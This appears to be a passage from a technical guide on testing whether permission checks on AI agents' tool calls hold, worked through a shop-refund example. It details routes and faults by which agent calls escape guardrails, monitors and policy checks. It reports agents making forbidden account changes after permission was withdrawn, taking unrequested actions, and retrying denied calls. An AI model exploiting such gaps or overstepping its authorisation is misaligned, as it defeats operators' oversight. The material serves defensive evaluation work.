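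Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, present EffectMatch, which compares all the lasting changes with a list that the application approved in advance. The agent can't write this list, since it would then be grading its own work. With *A* as the approved changes and *E* as the actual ones, there are three possible answers:

```
exact:           E is complete and E = A
diverged:        E is complete and E ≠ A
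indeterminate:   EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete
```

For a database, EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open. It records every write, including those made by triggers, and compares them with the approved list. If they match, it checks that nothing relevant has changed in the meantime, then commits. If they don't, it rolls everything back, so the customer never receives the $20. It also saves its decision, and later steps may run only if the saved record shows an exact match.

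In tests on three database tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 27 runs with an extra write, a missing row or an altered value. Ordinary execution and a checker that examined only the submitted commands both committed all 27. On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results. It also accepted every correct result in both sets.

A larger test on 206 tasks shows why it helps to check the outcome instead of error messages. A simpler method that discarded the work after any tool error rejected 21 of 618 correct results, all from agents that had recovered from an error. It also committed 276 wrong results that produced no error. EffectMatch got all of these right, although its approved lists for this test came from earlier correct runs. A real shop would have to write the lists from its own rules, which is probably the hardest part.

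Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 tests in which they stopped the process after it updated the state but before it wrote the final record. The business data was correct every time, but new processes would not continue because they found no final record. This is safe, but a person or program has to reconcile the records before work can resume. On 18 business tasks, the checks added only about a millisecond, not counting calls to models or outside services.

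EffectMatch can't hold back a payment made by another company. It can restrict what the request contains and check the result afterwards. It did much the same in a test on GitHub, where it read back the issues it had edited and detected all 40 unexpected title changes, but the changed titles stayed in place. For the refund, the shop could use the full method on its own order database and this weaker version on the payment service. If the service then reported a refund of $1200 instead of $120, the money would already be gone, but the manager could still hold back the confirmation email and alert the staff.

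## Testing that every call follows the order

A shop that buys or builds a tool manager still has to test whether real calls follow the order. One correct refund doesn't show this, because the agent may have other ways to reach the payment service. An evaluator should list those routes, check the traces they leave, and then break one step at a time to see what happens.

### Every route to a tool

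| Route | Example in the shop | How a call can miss the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function | `issue_refund` | A developer adds the tool but forgets its check |
| Built-in tool | A shell command that contacts the payment service | The check covers only functions the developer wrote |
| Hosted tool | A search that runs on the model provider's computers | The call never passes through the shop's software |
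| Remote server | An MCP server for tracking parcels | The server contacts other services itself |
| Nested agent | A returns agent working for the support agent | Its tools have separate settings |
| Retry | The refund tool resends after a timeout | The tool's own code repeats the request |
| Resumed run | A refund that staff approve the next day | The program resumes at dispatch and skips the fresh policy check |
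| Direct script | A nightly job that imports the refund function | The script doesn't use the manager at all |

Coverage can be uneven even within one product. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, tool guardrails cover function tools but not hosted tools or several built-in ones. According to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide, they also don't run on the call that hands a conversation to another agent, and a developer who turns an agent into a tool has no direct option to attach guardrails to that tool. Coverage changes between versions. Arcjet, a vendor comparing its own product with the SDK, reports that guardrails can now also cover tools from local MCP servers.

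Approvals apply in more places than guardrails do in the same SDK. OpenAI says a run also pauses when the tool that needs approval belongs to a nested agent. An evaluator who sees an approval card for a nested agent's refund call therefore can't assume that a guardrail also ran on that call.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths an agent's action can take and work out which ones a check can cover from each position. A gateway in front of web-based tool servers reliably covers one path. Permission rules inside the agent's own software cover five. Five other paths escape every position outside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls files, processes and network connections:

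- file and network operations that a tool's code performs directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs the agent gives to a scheduler
- processes that keep running after the call returns
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent's software

A check in the kernel could cover 13 of the 15 paths, but it has access to file names and network addresses, not the tool's name or the customer. Real products may also cover less than their position allows. Toyoda and colleagues tested one kernel-level product with 15 actions, and it checked seven and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. They also tested permission rules combined with a gateway. This setup checked every tool call, but the eight other actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. These tests covered only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the analysis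 is untested.

A supplier should be able to state which routes its product covers, as *Metis* (2026) asks of any permission gate. The evaluator can also search the code for unchecked calls. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that such a search finds direct calls to known functions but misses functions chosen at run time and calls inside third-party libraries. It suggests network rules as a backstop. If only the manager's machine can connect to the payment service, the nightly script fails even if no one has found it. Network rules don't protect local files, which need their own limits.

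Next, the evaluator should send the same calls down every route and compare the results. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, did this with Oathpost, a policy system of Shaw's own. Its four front ends (a wrapper in the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a coding agent's hook) shared one policy service. They agreed wherever Shaw could compare them, except in five cases. When a call contained a whole number of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook never queried the policy service. It either blocked the call without recording a decision or didn't stop it, depending on a setting.

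A call could contain an amount as large as nine quadrillion dollars, even though no customer is owed that much, because the model chooses the number and planted text can influence the model. The 186 test cases that came with Oathpost didn't reveal the defect. Shaw found it with 1,360 generated cases that used awkward numbers, characters and addresses.

An evaluator should also count the cases a route couldn't carry, because a result of "no differences found" would hide them. In Shaw's tests, the hook couldn't carry 77 percent of the cases, mostly because of how the test software was set up.

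### Properties to check on every trace

A program can read the manager's trace and check four properties:

1. Before each dispatch, the manager validated a call with the same digest.
2. Before each dispatch, the policy allowed that digest. If the policy returned "ask", a person approved the same digest, and a fresh policy check then didn't deny it.
3. The manager issued a usable credential only after these steps, and only for this call.
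4. The manager wrote a reservation before each dispatch, and every reservation ends in success, failure or an explicit "unknown".

Temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, can express the first two in one line:

```
□ ∀c,h:  dispatched(c,h) → ♦ validated(c,h) ∧ ♦ permitted(c,h)
```

Here *c* is a call and *h* is its digest. The box means "at every point in the trace" and the diamond means "at some earlier point". `permitted` stands for everything in the second property.

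The $120 refund leaves a trace that passes:

```
10:00:01   validated    9f3c   $120
10:00:01   policy       9f3c   ask
10:38:00   approved     9f3c   staff member 12
10:40:00   policy       9f3c   ask, covered by the approval
10:40:01   token        9f3c   t-52, valid for 2 minutes
10:40:02   reserved     9f3c
10:40:02   dispatched   9f3c
10:40:03   succeeded    9f3c   refund rf-3310
```

Another refund leaves one that fails:

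```
11:00:01   validated    52aa   $120
11:00:01   policy       52aa   ask
11:00:02   token        52aa   t-53              # too early
11:20:00   approved     52aa   staff member 12
11:20:01   reserved     e07b   $1200
11:20:01   dispatched   e07b                     # unknown digest
           (no further entries)                  # no outcome
```

The manager issued the token before anyone approved the refund. Something then changed the amount to $1200, and the manager sent a call that it had never validated, checked or shown to a reviewer. The trace also has no outcome for the reservation. A test that only counted approvals would miss the changed amount, because this trace has one approval and one dispatch. The checker should order entries by sequence number, since the clocks on two machines can differ.

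The manager can enforce the first three properties before it runs the tool, but it can't tell in advance whether a reservation will get an outcome. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules both during and after the run, checking what it can before each call and leaving rules about what must eventually happen until the run ends. The shop could instead set a deadline and report any reservation still open after a minute.

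One setting in their experiments blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model sends it again unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models they tested on artificial arithmetic tasks. It would be dangerous in the shop, because it would pay out a forbidden refund on the second attempt.

Trace rules work only if the trace records the events they refer to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied rules such as "every payment needs an earlier approval" to recorded agent runs. The rules fired on 70.1 percent of successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also on 29.3 percent of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 runs recorded an approval, and the user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, with no chance to approve anything. The rules could therefore detect only that an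 agent had done something risky.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for future traces. The refund entry in the previous section has many of them, such as the time, the tool and an approval, but it doesn't record where each value came from or whether that source is trusted. Their tests show why the source matters. One of their rules flagged payments to anyone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. When they planted a single line that looked like account data, the rule missed 94 percent of the payments it had flagged before. It caught all of them again once they restricted it to answers from lookups the agent had actually made. The shop's checker should likewise use only events the manager wrote, never text that a customer could have supplied.

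A trace with every event in the right order doesn't show that each decision was correct. *Agenra* points out that a monitor can confirm that an approval exists and that the system has used it up, but not that the reviewer judged well. A bug could also make a policy check wrongly record "allow" for a $700 refund without changing the order of events. The evaluator can catch this error by applying the written rules to the recorded facts again and comparing the result with the recorded decision.

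The evaluator also needs records that the manager didn't write. *TraceGrant* (2026) separates permission for a call from proof of what ran, and checks the tool, arguments and result afterwards. For the shop, the best such record is the payment service's own list of refunds. If a refund on that list has no matching dispatch in the trace, it came through a route that nobody had found.

### Breaking one step at a time

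Ordinary refunds rarely test the order, because nothing changes between one step and the next. The evaluator has to cause the changes, using a mock payment service that counts refunds:

| Fault | Expected result | What a wrong order looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A hook changes $120 to $1200 after approval | The digests differ, so the manager refuses and validates the changed call | A dispatch with a digest nobody approved |
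| The policy service is down | Refusal, with no approval card and no token | A token or card with no policy decision before it |
| The reviewer never answers | The request expires and the shop alerts someone | The refund runs at the deadline |
| The returns desk refunds $60 during the wait | The fresh policy check refuses the call | The last policy check comes before the approval, and the customer gets $180 |
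| The token expires before dispatch | The manager repeats the policy check and requests a new token | The token is older than the approval |
| The sandbox doesn't start | Refusal before the manager requests a token | The tool runs anyway, or a token exists with no sandbox |
| The manager crashes just after dispatch | One refund, and an outcome or "unknown" after the restart | Two refunds, or a refund with no reservation |
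| The trace store is unavailable | Refusal, because the manager can't save the reservation | The refund goes out and the first write fails afterwards |

Before any of these tests, the evaluator should confirm that the checks are running. Toyoda and colleagues start every measurement with an action that the policy must deny, and continue only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. In the shop, that action could be a $700 refund. Without this step, a policy service that is still starting up could look like a missing check.

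Tests should inject faults into the connections between components. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this with small programs placed between an agent and its tools, guardrails and other agents, so the agent's own code stays the same. One injected fault causes a guardrail to record "pass" for a request that breaks the policy.

For the crash test, *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes a useful sequence in which the service accepts the request, carries it out and prepares a response, which the test software then drops. The test result comes from the service's stored data, not the agent's account. The evaluator should also crash the manager just before dispatch, because recovery then starts from a different point, though the correct result is still at most one refund.

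The shop's tests also need one score for whether the customer got the right refund and another for whether anyone had authorised it, because an agent that finishes the task without permission should still fail. In three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before it changed a customer's account. Four of the five models made the forbidden change every time, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it only compares the final database with the expected one.

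Retries need their own test. In one case in *DelegateGuard* (2026), a model was denied permission to send a forbidden message, tried to send the same message again, and was denied again. A manager that checks only first attempts would have let the retry through.

Finally, the evaluator should check that the tests can detect faults. Shaw made each front end drop the arguments before asking the policy service. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision didn't change, and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the fault. The shop's tests could easily miss the same fault. If a bug removes the amount from a $700 refund, the policy denies the call because the amount is missing. The test expects a denial and passes, even though the policy never compared the amount with the ceiling. It's also useful to delete one line, such as the fresh policy check after approval, and see whether any test fails.

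### Protections that researchers test separately

Most of these faults involve at least two steps, but much of the research studies one protection at a time. In a July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi sorted 39 papers into 17 categories. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. These papers therefore don't show whether a sandbox or a policy stops more of the same attacks, or how much the shop gains by having both.

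Research on check-to-use flaws has a similar problem. Two papers study agents that act on outdated facts, and four study threats to MCP, including tools whose descriptions mislead the agent. These groups don't cite each other. Rashidi argues that the two kinds of flaw share a structure, since a program can check a tool's description once and trust it on every later call, just as it can check an order and act after the order has changed. Checking again immediately before use could help with both.

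Rashidi finds three more gaps. Researchers rarely test defences against the weaknesses that others have measured in real policies. Every enforcement paper assumes that the policy is correct. And none of the access-control papers covers agents that use their permissions for actions nobody requested. In one study, the rate of such actions in Claude Code rose from 0 to 17.1 percent when the prompt no longer stated what the agent was authorised to do.

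The search wasn't exhaustive, and eight of the categories contain only one paper, so some of the missing comparisons may exist elsewhere. A shop can run a small comparison itself by testing the same attacks with the policy alone, the sandbox alone, and both together. The policy should stop a refund to the wrong customer, which the sandbox can't detect, and the sandbox should stop a script from reading a private file, which the policy may not detect from the command.

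### What zero failures means

Besides the 29 failed attempts by an attacking model described earlier, Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared attacks and found no bypass. Even ideal tests of this size couldn't show that the failure rate is zero.

Suppose a checker lets through a share *p* of all attacks. The chance that it stops *n* independent, randomly chosen attacks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound, the largest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with seeing no failures:

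```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 48:   p ≈ 6%
n = 29:   p ≈ 10%
```

If these had been random samples, ScopeGate could still have let through about one attack in 17, or one in ten. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The ten legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed put the bound on wrongful denials at 26 percent.

Neither set of attacks was a random sample, so even these bounds don't really apply. Mellafe Zuvic chose the 48 attacks to cover known tricks, such as look-alike characters and strange numbers. The attacking model was given the reason for each denial before it tried again, so its attempts weren't independent. The prepared attacks also helped find and fix the NaN bug, so the final zero partly reflects repairs made to pass them. Mellafe Zuvic says the results hold only for these attacks and this attacker.

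A failure rate can also understate the risk from an attacker who looks for failures. The large-number defect in Shaw's system affected 5 of 1,360 generated cases, or about 0.4 percent, but an attacker who knew about it could use such a number every time. Zero failures is still useful evidence when the report lists the routes, faults and inputs it covers. For a rule as simple as the $500 ceiling, the shop would probably learn more from testing a few well-chosen amounts on every route than from testing thousands of random ones.

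### Measuring delay, false denials and reviewer load

A manager that stops every bad refund could still be too slow or too strict to use. Delay is the easiest problem to measure, as long as the shop separates software time from human time. In the passing trace above, the reviewer took 38 minutes and the policy check took a fraction of a second, so an average over both would be of little use.

Shaw timed the software part on one laptop by sending the same 77 cases through all four front ends, in shuffled order, after a warm-up. The median time was 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper in the agent's code, 43.9 for the hook, 54.7 for the proxy and 91.8 for the MCP gateway. The shop should also look at the slowest 1 percent of calls, because those are the ones that run into time limits.

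False denials need two rates. Suppose customers make 1,000 legitimate refund requests in a month, and the manager denies 50 requests, of which 20 were legitimate:

```
Legitimate requests denied:       20 / 1,000  =   2%
Denials that were wrong:          20 / 50     =  40%
```

The first rate shows how many honest customers the shop turns away, and the second shows how far its staff can trust a denial. Someone has to read a sample of denials to find the 20, preferably without seeing the manager's reason first. It also helps to track what happened after each denial, since a customer who got the refund on a second attempt lost less than one who gave up.

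For reviewers, the shop should track requests per shift, reading time, time in the queue and expired requests. A high approval rate may mean that the requests are all fine or that the reviewer has stopped reading. The shop can find out by occasionally adding wrong requests that can't pay anyone and counting how many the reviewers approve.

Besides the alarm on validation failures, AWS recommends one for sudden rises in denied calls, and a review of tool permissions every quarter.

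### Introducing a policy in log-only mode

A shop that follows AWS's advice to log a new policy's decisions before enforcing them could take these steps:

1. Run last month's refunds through the new rules and fix the obvious mistakes.
2. Turn on log-only mode for live calls.
3. Have staff examine every call on which the old and new rules disagree.
4. Enforce the new rules for a small share of customers, repeat the fault tests, and then extend them to everyone.

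Elkoussy and Perez give each rule its own severity, from logging to blocking, so a team could also enforce its rules one at a time.

The log gives an early estimate of reviewer load. If the new rules return "ask" for 180 refunds in ten working days, staff can expect 18 requests a day, or nine minutes of reading at 30 seconds each. If the count is 1,800, reading would take 90 minutes a day, and the shop will want to change the rules before requests start going to staff.

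Log-only mode can't show how the agent reacts to a denial, because the agent never receives one. It also distorts the results of rules that use running totals. Suppose the agent proposes two $300 refunds on a $700 order, and the old checks allow both. The log shows "ask" for the first and "deny" for the second, because the total would reach $600. Under enforcement, a reviewer might refuse the first refund, and the second would then also get "ask".

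Switching to enforcement may also change less than the shop expects. In Shaw's system, when the policy service gives no usable answer, a policy in enforcing mode still lets calls through by default and only raises an alert. A separate setting makes it fail closed. The shop should therefore repeat the policy-outage test as soon as it turns enforcement on.
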